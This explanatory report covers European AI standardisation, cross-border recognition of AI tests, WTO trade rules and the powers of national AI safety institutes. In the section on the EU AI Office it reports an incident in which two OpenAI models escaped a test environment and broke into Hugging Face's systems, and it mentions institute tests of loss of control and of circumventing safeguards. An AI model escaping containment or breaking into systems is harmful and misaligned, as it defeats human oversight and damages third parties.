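| 5, leadership | Adopts an AI policy and assigns roles | Write a strategy for complying with the Act, including how to handle changes to a system |
| 6, planning | Assesses risks by its own criteria | Use the Act's risk management process, aimed at harm to people |
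| 7, support | Provides staff, training and documents | Keep the records the Act prescribes; technical documentation must last ten years |
| 8, operation | Carries out its plans and repeats its assessments | Set procedures for design control, data management, and testing before, during and after development |
| 9, evaluation | Audits itself and reviews the results | Monitor each system after sale |
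| 10, improvement | Corrects failures | Report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days |

A firm certified to ISO/IEC 42001 has a head start, because several of the 38 measures in the standard's annex concern data, testing and telling users about incidents. But the standard lets a firm leave some measures out, so its system may have gaps that Article 17 does not allow, even though the article lets smaller firms run a simpler system. The firm would have to add the missing procedures, most easily by following EN 18286. It would also have to meet the requirements for the software itself, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it would have to complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark that shows a product meets EU rules, and register the system in an EU database.

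The Commission's case is strong on substance, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to correct problems internally, and this cannot be read as a duty to report them to a regulator. It is less clear that Europe needed a wholly separate document, since an international standard with European additions would have spared companies a second management system. But the medical precedent is only partly helpful, because ISO 13485 was a standard for regulated manufacturers, whereas SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001 for any organisation that uses AI. Fitting it to Article 17 would have meant changing its definition of risk, on which every other part depends.

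### Missed deadlines and unfinished drafts

The first request set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC warned of significant delays in September 2024, and the amended request gave them until 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the Commission adopted it. They missed that date too. In its slides, the secretariat attributes the delay to technical difficulty, the time needed to reach consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard. The Commission had also asked for the standards before lawmakers had settled the law's final text.

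In October 2025 the governing boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts. A draft that did well at the public enquiry could skip the formal vote.

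Both measures are open to objection. A small group works faster partly because fewer people can object to its decisions, and the working groups would see its drafts only for information and final comments. Skipping the formal vote matters more, because comments from the enquiry normally lead to changes before publication but would now wait for the next version of the standard. If a union spotted a flaw in the rules on human oversight, the flaw might gain legal force years before it was corrected. CEN-CENELEC (2026) told committee officers that the organisations representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment may comment at both the enquiry and the formal vote, so they would also lose an opportunity to comment.

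CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted those organisations, that the enquiry remains open to everyone and that the measures are temporary. They also had to weigh these drawbacks against the harm of having no standards when the law took effect.

European lawmakers removed some of that pressure by delaying the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July. The Commission had proposed tying the start of the rules to the availability of standards, with a final cut-off, but lawmakers chose fixed dates of December 2027 and August 2028. Legal 500 warns that companies should therefore not count on another extension if the standards are delayed again. Systems already on the market when the rules begin will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, which gives suppliers a reason to launch early.

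The table shows the main texts. Only the first had appeared in the Official Journal when European Parliament Research updated its count on 21 October 2026, and JTC 21 was still developing the rest. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject of the request | Article of the Act | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286, published and cited |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 |
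| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 on bias |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1; prEN ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Accuracy and robustness | 15 | prEN 18281 on computer vision; prEN ISO/IEC 23282 on language |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | A draft framework |

The work has been unsettled, as the numbering of prEN 18229 shows. In April 2026 *AI Agents Under EU Law* still listed its second part as covering accuracy and robustness. A later list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, has the second part covering transparency and a third covering human oversight. JTC 21 has also finished a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which is not one of the ten subjects the Commission requested. The amended request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission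 may have to extend it before the remaining drafts are complete.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's part in this process. It based its legal argument on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The group concluded that the drafting should be as open as lawmaking is expected to be. It wanted JTC 21 to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and consultants to name their clients. It also argued that a few large technology companies dominated the work.

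The European Commission answered that drafting is a private activity, that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, and that disclosure before then would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups, because they would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. That is a good reason to include companies, but it does not explain why the public should not know which ones take part. JTC 21's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

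The Commission responded to the charge of industry dominance by citing a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, launched in March 2025. It found that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the participants. Outsiders cannot check this because the results are on a password-protected platform. "Independent" experts may also include consultants with corporate clients, and a headcount does not show who writes the text.

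The Commission has firmer evidence on leadership. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the working group for the quality, risk and conformity assessment standards. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) chairs the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The environmental coalition ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work. EU grants support all four. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, but those sums cover their work on all kinds of standards, including those for toys and lifts.

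In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that important questions about transparency remained open. She closed the case on 25 November. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before it approves them and is working to widen participation. But she also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested ways to do so. The finding clears the Commission's conduct but does not settle whether companies have too much influence in JTC 21. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society groups, has asked for similar reforms to standard-setting in general. Its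 opinion *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* calls for more funding for under-represented groups and clearer governance of technical committees.

### Countries outside the EU

The public enquiry is open to all interested parties, so a software company in Nairobi can comment on a European draft. It has to do so through a European national body, because Kenya's own body has no role in the process. A large foreign company can also nominate experts through a subsidiary in a member country, but few small companies have one.

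Only members of CEN and CENELEC have votes in JTC 21, so China's national body, an equal voter in SC 42, has none. Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and Serbia are members, but a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation allows only national bodies notified by EU member states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein to decide whether to adopt standards requested by the Commission. Under that wording, British experts can help to draft a harmonised standard for AI, but Britain cannot take part in the decision to adopt it. BSI still publishes the resulting standard as BS EN 18286:2026 and promotes it to exporters.

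Countries further from Europe have most influence when JTC 21 adopts an international text. Brazil, for example, could vote on the final drafts of the logging standard on the same terms as Germany. These countries have no such vote on the quality and risk management standards, because JTC 21 chose to write its own texts.

The Act applies to companies in many countries that have no vote on the standards. It covers any provider that puts a high-risk system on the EU market, wherever it is based, and it can also apply when only the system's output is used in the EU. If the Nairobi company sold exam-scoring software to a school in Lisbon, it would have to appoint a representative in the EU and meet the same requirements as a Portuguese rival. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help it organise the work but would not give it the presumption of conformity, or settle whether European assessors would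 accept test results from a Kenyan laboratory. The company may also find it harder to read the standard. The right of access to documents behind the court's 2024 ruling belongs to EU citizens and to people and companies based in the Union, so the Kenyan firm would probably have to buy its copy.

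## Recognition across borders: when one country's tests count in another

A certificate from Singapore or a test report from Kenya can help a firm sell AI abroad, but how much it helps depends on what the issuing and importing countries have agreed. Officials call almost any such agreement "interoperability". The term covers five arrangements, which save an exporter very different amounts of work.

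### Five kinds of interoperability

ISO/IEC 22989 gives countries a common set of terms and definitions for AI. Japan's safety institute and NIST also compared their terms in April 2024 and their concepts that September. Shared terms help a regulator understand a foreign test report, but they don't give it a reason to accept the results.

A crosswalk is a document that maps the requirements of one framework onto those of another. One links Singapore's AI Verify with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance with four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. IMDA (2023) announced it on 13 October 2023 as part of a partnership between the two governments. The version from NIST (2023) matches the first item under "govern", on transparent and effective risk policies, with AI Verify items under nine headings, including security and fairness. A Singaporean firm can therefore see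 which of its existing checks are relevant to the American item.

Crosswalks show that two requirements concern the same subject, but not that they are equally demanding. IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) extends the mapping to generative AI, listing paired reference numbers in two columns without indicating how closely each pair matches. One Singaporean check, Accountability 9.10.1, is paired with 19 American actions and is unlikely to satisfy all of them fully. NIST cautions in its *Crosswalk Documents* that listing a crosswalk does not imply endorsement or mean that one framework fully covers the other.

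Identical adoption means a national or regional body publishes an international standard as its own without changing the technical content. Europe did this with the AI vocabulary standard, and Singapore has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. A firm can then follow one text in several countries, although each country may still require its own auditors.

In a mutual recognition agreement, each side accepts the other's conformity assessments, such as tests and certificates, though their rules can differ. Under the EU's agreement with Japan, for example, a Japanese body can check radio equipment against European requirements before export. No agreement between governments appears to do this for AI. Gan (2026), in *Speech By Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong*, described "Tested once; accepted in many places" as an aspiration for the people who work on standards and testing.

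Equivalence is the most far-reaching form of recognition, in which one country accepts that a product meeting another country's rules also satisfies its own. No country appears to have done this for AI law. The EU and Brazil have recognised each other's privacy rules, which is a close parallel, but those decisions concern transfers of personal data, so a Brazilian AI product still has to meet the EU's AI Act.

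### Who checks the checkers

A buyer in London cannot easily tell whether an auditor in Singapore is competent. Accreditation is meant to solve this problem. Accreditation bodies examine laboratories, inspectors and certifiers against international standards and approve them for particular kinds of work. They also evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass join an arrangement to recognise one another's accreditations.

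Until the end of 2025 there were two such arrangements, one run by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) and the other by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which dealt mainly with certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit organisation registered in New Zealand, replaced both on 1 January 2026, according to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organizations* (2026). Existing accreditations and marks remain valid during the change. The Singapore Accreditation Council is a full member, according to its announcement *SAC Maintains Full Recognition Following Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch*. The London buyer can therefore rely on a chain of checks in which the council approves the certifier and foreign accreditors evaluate the council.

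This arrangement binds accreditation bodies rather than governments. IAF advises regulators to prepare to refer to it in their laws and specifications. Where regulators have not done so, officials and buyers decide for themselves how much weight to give an accredited foreign certificate. Large buyers can also require accreditation without any law. Rolls-Royce, for example, requires suppliers to its Singapore plant to meet accredited standards for calibration and testing (Fu, 2026, *Speech by Minister-in-charge of Trade Relations Grace Fu*).

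Accreditation suits an ISO/IEC 42001 audit better than a red-team report, because an accreditor needs a settled method to judge the work against, and ISO/IEC 42119-8, Singapore's proposal on red teaming, is unfinished. Software also changes more often than most goods, so a report on an older version may reveal little about the one on sale. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a catalogue entry for a European technical report, lists metrics, data quality and what terms mean in practice among the difficulties of assessing AI.

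### Article 39 of the AI Act

Article 39 of the AI Act allows a conformity assessment body from a non-EU country to do the work of a notified body if the EU has concluded an agreement with that country. The body must also meet the requirements for European notified bodies in Article 31, or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. The European Commission's *Article 39* includes the amendments of July 2026, which left this article unchanged.

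A Singaporean assessor authorised under Article 39 would apply the AI Act, not Singapore's framework. The article provides only that such a body "may" be authorised, so it would have no right to authorisation even if an agreement existed. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, a law firm's guide, pairs the article with recital 127, which links mutual recognition to the EU's trade commitments and calls on the Commission to pursue agreements. None appears to exist yet for the AI Act. *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine, 2024) found that the EU was not promoting AI governance in its trade or digital economy agreements, the obvious places to begin.

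Article 39 matters only when the Act requires a notified body. That requirement applies mainly to biometric systems and to AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices (고, 2026, *EU AI Act가 WTO TBT 협정의 이행에 제기하는 법적 도전과 과제*). Most of the harmonised standards are still unfinished, so biometrics providers cannot yet use them to avoid a notified body.

Trade secrets give firms a reason to want such agreements. A notified body has full access to the data used to train and test a system and can, if necessary, examine the trained model. 고, a Korean trade ministry official writing in a personal capacity, warns that this access could conflict with the duty to protect confidential business information. Under Article 39, a firm could open its model to an assessor at home, subject to its own country's courts, instead of sending material abroad.

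### What the trade rules ask

The main treaty on these questions is the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). It separates technical regulations, which are compulsory, from standards, which are not.

| Article | What it asks of members | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | Use relevant international standards as a basis for technical regulations | Does not apply if the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim |
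| 2.7 | Give positive consideration to accepting foreign regulations as equivalent | The importing country must be satisfied that they fulfil its own aims |
| 6.1 | Accept foreign assessment results whenever possible, even if the procedures differ | The importing country must be satisfied that they give equivalent assurance |
| 6.3 | Be willing to negotiate mutual recognition agreements | Encouragement only |
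| 6.4 | Let foreign assessors take part on equal terms | Encouragement only |

Article 2.7 only requires the EU to seriously consider treating Singapore's framework as equivalent to the AI Act. Article 6.1 is stronger because it requires members to take accreditation into account as a sign of competence. But it lets them limit acceptance to results from designated bodies, much as Article 39 does. A critic could still object that the AI Act rules out a foreign assessor without an agreement, however competent it is, whereas acceptance under Article 6.1 depends on whether the assessment gives enough assurance.

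### Do Europe's own standards breach those rules?

*Europe Goes Protectionist on Global Technical Standards* (2023), from the American think tank ITIF, made an early version of this charge. It argued that the EU had set its standards bodies an unworkable deadline and ignored years of work by ISO and IEC, and that it could use any delay to justify writing its own common specifications. The Commission has not written any so far. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels Regulatory Assertiveness Collides with Standards Development Process Diplomacy* reported later calls to pause the European work until its relationship to SC 42's standards was clear.

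As a legal claim about EN 18286, which JTC 21 wrote instead of adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the argument needs five premises:

1. The treaty covers the AI systems in question.
2. Its rule on international standards applies to the European text.
3. ISO/IEC 42001 is a relevant international standard.
4. Europe did not use it as a basis.
5. It would have been effective and appropriate for Europe's aim.

The treaty covers trade in goods, so whether it applies to an AI system depends largely on how the firm sells it. 고 thinks it probably applies to AI built into a physical product, such as a lift. Recruitment software that customers use through a browser looks more like a service, which falls under a different WTO agreement. The EU notified the WTO of its AI proposal under the treaty in 2021, so it would struggle to argue that the treaty covers none of the Act. Sekine concludes that WTO rules are poorly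 suited to AI in any case.

Article 2.4 governs compulsory rules such as the AI Act. EN 18286 is voluntary, so a separate code of practice in the treaty applies to it. That code also tells standards bodies to build on international texts, but it expressly lets them depart from texts that would give insufficient protection. Critics can reply that the presumption of conformity makes a voluntary standard hard to avoid. In a dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's appeal judges treated an American labelling scheme as compulsory even though nobody had to use the label, partly because the law allowed no other way to claim that tuna was dolphin-safe. But the AI Act leaves firms another way to prove compliance, so a challenge to Article 17 would have a stronger legal basis than one to EN 18286.

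ISO/IEC 42001 probably counts as a relevant international standard. *International Food Standards and WTO Law* (Maidana-Eletti, 2014) explains that the judges in the tuna case required a standards body to be open to all WTO members, and rejected one that admitted countries by invitation only. ISO and IEC are far more open than that. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers the same subject as Article 17, a firm's procedures for managing its AI work.

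It is harder to settle whether Europe used the standard as a basis. The leading case is from 2002, when Peru challenged a European rule that reserved the name "sardines" for one species. An international food standard let sellers use the name for 20 other species if they added a qualifier, such as a country's name. The WTO Appellate Body held that a text cannot be the basis of a rule that contradicts it, and Europe lost. ISO/IEC 42001 likewise lets a firm leave out some measures if it can justify doing so, which Article 17 forbids. But the standard also leaves the law to define unacceptable risk, and Europe can argue that the Act fills that gap.

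The final premise is the hardest for a challenger to establish. The WTO Appellate Body required Peru to show that the international standard could achieve Europe's aims and was suitable for them. The European Commission wants its AI standards to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and rights could count as a legitimate aim because the treaty's list is open-ended. A challenger would have to show that a standard letting managers set their own risk tolerance can provide that protection, and the Commission has specific objections to that standard.

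A general appeal to European values would probably not be enough for this defence, since Peru met its burden partly because the evidence did not show that consumers in most EU countries linked the word "sardines" to a single species. The treaty also requires countries to use the relevant parts of a standard where those parts are suitable, so even if Europe was right to reject the definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001, a challenger could ask why it did not keep the clauses on internal audit. The argument that Europe breached the rules therefore looks weak for risk management, more plausible for routine procedures, and mostly irrelevant for logging, where JTC 21 is adopting the international text.

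고 sees a possible conflict if the EU judged ISO/IEC standards inadequate and imposed its own common specifications, but Article 41 of the Act allows a provider to use another solution that is at least as good. A complaint about the strictness of the checks is more promising, because the treaty forbids assessments stricter than an importing country needs for adequate confidence. 고 suggests that requiring a new assessment after every minor update could break that rule. China told the WTO in 2022 that machine learning could not realistically meet the draft Act's requirement for error-free, complete data. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible".

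### One Singaporean firm, three markets

Suppose a Singaporean firm sells software that ranks job applicants. It has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certifier and a report from a specialist red team. It wants customers in the EU, the United States and Britain.

Under the EU's high-risk rules the firm will not need a notified body, so an Article 39 agreement would not help it. It will have to check its quality system against Article 17, compare its technical file with the Act's requirements, and confirm that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the file. It will then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. The certificate supports part of the Article 17 check. The firm can also add the red-team report to the file as evidence on security and robustness, and no rule requires that report to come from a European laboratory.

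The firm will still need to repeat some of the tests. The Act requires its data to suit the place where customers will use the system. Tests of bias between groups of Singaporean applicants are weak evidence of how the software ranks applicants in Poland, and attacks written in English may miss failures in Polish. The red team would also have to examine the version the firm sells in Europe.

An American customer might ask how the firm's work fits the NIST framework. NIST publishes a crosswalk from Microsoft that pairs the framework with a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it matches the framework's item on fitting risk management to an organisation's risk tolerance with the standard's clauses on assessing and treating risk. With it, the firm can answer the customer's questionnaire faster, but the customer decides whether the answers are good enough. State and city rules on hiring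 software may require separate checks.

British law has no counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk regime, although rules on discrimination and data protection apply. A British buyer can trace the certificate through the accreditation system and accept it. In June 2026 Gan announced a memorandum on early AI standards work between Singapore and the British, Korean, Australian and Canadian standards bodies. It covers testing, certification and cross-border pilots, which could later lead to recognition, but it does not oblige a British buyer to accept the red-team report.

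| Document | EU | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Supports the firm's own check; no presumption of conformity | Useful if the customer accepts it | Useful if the customer accepts it |
| Red-team report | Can go in the technical file if it covers the right version and use | Customer decides | Customer decides |
| Bias tests | Redo for European applicants | Redo for American applicants | Redo for British applicants |
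| Article 17 procedures and technical file | Fill the gaps left by ISO/IEC 42001 | Not required | Not required |
| Declaration, CE mark, EU representative and registration | New | Not required | Not required |

An invented example shows where recognition would save money. In it, an audit costs €30,000, a red-team exercise €40,000, new bias tests €15,000 per market, and the extra procedures and paperwork for the EU €50,000. The firm has already paid for its certificate and first red-team report, so the table includes only additional costs. In the middle case, buyers accept the certificate, but the American and British customers each want a new red-team exercise.

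| Additional cost | No recognition: every market repeats everything | Certificate accepted, red team repeated twice | Certificate and red-team report accepted everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | €90,000 | €0 | €0 |
| Red-team exercises | €120,000 | €80,000 | €0 |
| Bias tests | €45,000 | €45,000 | €45,000 |
| EU procedures and paperwork | €50,000 | €50,000 | €50,000 |
| Total | €305,000 | €175,000 | €95,000 |

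Full recognition cuts the bill by €210,000, or about 69%, compared with repeating everything. The middle case is closer to the firm's position today, and its largest remaining saving, €80,000, depends on customers trusting the same red-team report. A common testing method, such as the one Singapore has proposed, would help with that. Mutual recognition would not remove the €50,000 for EU procedures and paperwork, because the firm would still have to satisfy the AI Act. Only equivalence could remove that cost, and even then the bias tests would still be worth repeating, because applicants differ between markets.

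## Safety institutes: what they can and cannot do

The Singaporean firm in the last example relied on a specialist team to attack its software. Several governments now employ their own testers for the most capable general-purpose models. These safety institutes can tell a developer or a minister what a model can do, but most cannot require anyone to act on the findings.

### What makes a body a safety institute

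*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) examines the British, American and Japanese institutes when each was less than a year old. All three were technical government bodies with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, and none could regulate. The paper divides their work into research, standards and international cooperation. In research, the institutes develop tests and ways of making models safer. In standards, they turn the results into guidelines or pass them to the committees that write formal standards. Through international cooperation, they exchange methods and findings. Testing involves all three functions, because an institute needs research to design a test, an agreed procedure to repeat it and partners to compare results with.

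In 2024 only the British institute had published much about its tests. It examined whether models could help with cyberattacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways people would struggle to control. It also tested how easily users could get round the models' safeguards. By March 2025 the institute had evaluated 16 models, according to *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025).

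Suppose a developer has trained a model that can break into hospital networks. If the developer agrees, a safety institute can test the model, report the result to the company and to ministers, and suggest safeguards, but it cannot stop the release. A regulator can order the company to change the model or take it off the market, and can fine the company if it refuses. A standards body would not examine the model, but its members might vote on a common method for measuring such skills. A private evaluator, such as the London firm Apollo Research, might run the same test as the institute, but only if the developer gives it access. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluators, yet their companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

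An institute that relies on consent has the same weakness as the private evaluator, but it has the advantages of belonging to a government. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies give institutes access to their models partly because they expect tougher rules if they refuse, and that other agencies may share sensitive information with an institute. Knowing which steps in making a weapon are hardest, for example, would help testers decide what to ask a model. Araujo and colleagues also note the criticism that close relations with developers could make an institute less impartial.

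### Bodies that strain the definition

The EU's AI Office does the work of a safety institute but also enforces the AI Act, so a lack of regulatory power is better seen as a common feature of the early institutes than as a requirement. The AI Office's enforcement power matters to anyone who shares information with it, because a worrying test result could become evidence against the company that built the model. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore suggest that the AI Office and the British institute could jointly test models already on the market, but each run their own tests when these need sensitive information or special access.

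Other bodies coordinate more than they test. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on evaluation work from abroad. India's institute, set up around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, was to work virtually across existing institutions. Kenya joined the Network without a dedicated institute. A definition of a safety institute that required laboratory work would exclude all three, although they can still pass foreign methods on to their own regulators and companies. A partner that wants a second opinion on a dangerous model needs to know who will run the test.

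The American body is hard to classify because it belongs to NIST, a standards agency. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, writes guidelines with other parts of NIST and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Araujo and colleagues list overlap with standards organisations among the criticisms of institutes, and CAISSI clearly has this overlap. The overlap also helps, because a test method can become official guidance without leaving the agency, but CAISSI has no vote in SC 42.

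In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a release of 30 November 2026, 10 Downing Street promised that Britain's institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Whatever the institute publishes will be a proposal until a recognised body adopts it.

### London and Washington: testing by consent

The British institute is a directorate of the science ministry. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that the institute has no legal power to make companies share models, and that only new legislation could change that. Developers let the institute test models before release under voluntary agreements. That access lapsed for 17 days in the autumn of 2026, after the White House asked American companies to hold new models back.

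Developers and other governments take the institute seriously partly because it is well funded. It received £240 million in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also built Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which several other national institutes now use. Foreign institutes can keep using it even if Britain loses early access to models again.

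The institute also has political influence, though it cannot order developers to do anything. In November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this judgement highly uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Burnham cited the letter when he argued before a parliamentary committee for a G20 agreement on AI. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI.

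CAISSI also tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and it now works with developers including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, although most of the leading developers are American. The rest of the US government has much stronger powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which CAISSI is part of, temporarily imposed export restrictions affecting Anthropic. Developers may therefore find it harder to refuse CAISSI than the agreements imply.

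### Brussels: testing by law

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, sets out the powers by article. They form a sequence, though the Office need not use every step:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a provider.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it. The Act mentions access through an API, the channel by which other software queries a model, and access to source code.
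3. Under Article 93, it can tell the provider to correct a problem, and can have the model restricted or withdrawn from the market.
4. Under Article 101, it can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is thus €300 million. For a developer with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is only €6 million, so the maximum is €15 million.

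The Office first used these powers on 29 August. It sent one set of information requests about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that developers of some of the most advanced models received them. The Office sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Office can evaluate a model if the answers are insufficient.

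It is doubtful that the Office has enough people to do so often. The unit responsible had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In March 2025 the Office had not carried out any technical evaluations and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser. It has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Those appointments help, but a part-time panel cannot replace engineers who test models every day.

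The Office also has to decide how firmly to use its powers. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that it intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Researchers and campaign groups urged it to act early, arguing that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. They could point to July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. The EU also faced pressure against strict enforcement, as Donald Trump had just threatened it over a fine on Google under a different law.

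The British institute has years of testing experience, far more than the AI Office, but it depends on developers' goodwill, while the AI Office can insist on access. Developers may speak more freely to an institute that cannot punish them, but those with something to hide are the most likely to refuse a voluntary test. The AI Office's reach is also limited, because a company can avoid its rules by keeping a model out of the European market.

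| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None of its own | Can demand information, order changes and fine |
| Access to models | Voluntary, before release | Voluntary, before release | Can require it under the AI Act |
| Money | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in 2026 | $10 million a year | €46.5 million at its creation |
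| Staff | Dozens of researchers in 2024 | About a dozen in 2024 | 36 in the enforcement unit, July 2026 |
| Political direction | Science ministry; advises the prime minister | Commerce Department, with growing White House control | European Commission |

### The smaller institutes

The other institutes have no powers over developers comparable to the AI Office's, and most have less money than the British institute. Much of the information comparing them dates from 2024, when Araujo and colleagues could not find out how much Japan or France was spending.

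| Country | Institute or host | Money | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Part of a government technology agency under the economy ministry | Unclear in 2024 | Surveys, evaluation methods and guidance |
| South Korea | Opened in November 2024 at ETRI, a state research institute | No comparable figure | Research and testing |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, an existing research centre given the role in 2024 | $37 million at its creation in 2022 | Research; IMDA develops the state's testing tools |
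| Canada | Government institute, opened in November 2024 | C$50 million | Research and evaluation |
| France | A national evaluation centre, followed by a new institute in 2025 | Unclear in 2024 | Evaluation, alongside innovation |
| Kenya | No dedicated institute when it joined the Network | None for an institute | Government participation in the Network |
| India | Spread across existing institutions since 2025 | No comparable figure | Safety alongside uses in health, education and farming |

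The institutes in this group have less access to models than the British and American ones. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues expected Canada and the EU to depend on American and British partners for the most advanced evaluation work, because both had fewer resources and specialists and weaker links with the leading companies. The EU has since gained a legal right to access models, but Canada has not. An institute without early access can still test downloadable models, including in languages that larger institutes neglect.

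Members of the group also differ in political direction. France gave innovation more weight than the first institutes did, and gave the summit series that Britain had started a new name, the AI Action Summit. Araujo and colleagues predicted that a model combining safety with the benefits of AI could attract more developing countries, and pointed to the debate in India. India's institute appeared a few months later. A wider mandate makes an institute easier to justify in a country with no frontier developer. But it also spreads a small staff over more subjects, which may leave little time for the tests that Britain and the United States consider urgent.

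### New names and changed purposes

The British institute began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Most of the tests the institute had published already concerned misuse and loss of control, so its daily work probably changed less than the new name suggests. It still describes its goal as advanced AI that is safe, secure and beneficial.

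The US AI Safety Institute was first renamed in 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Robertson's *US removes 'safety' from AI Safety Institute* reported that the Commerce Department said the new centre would ensure American dominance of AI standards. Foreign institutes that had partnered with a safety body now had a partner whose declared purpose included outcompeting other countries.

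In September 2026 Trump began to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and CAISI became CAISSI. This second renaming left the mission text nearly identical to the earlier version in NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, except that "SI" replaced "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, but CAISSI's remit covers commercial AI in general, not only such systems.

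### An American institute without a permanent head

CAISSI lost two directors in 2026. The administration first chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, and dismissed Burns within days. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over in late April and resigned in July. The department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has been acting head since, and the centre had no permanent leader when the Associated Press published its findings on 8 November.

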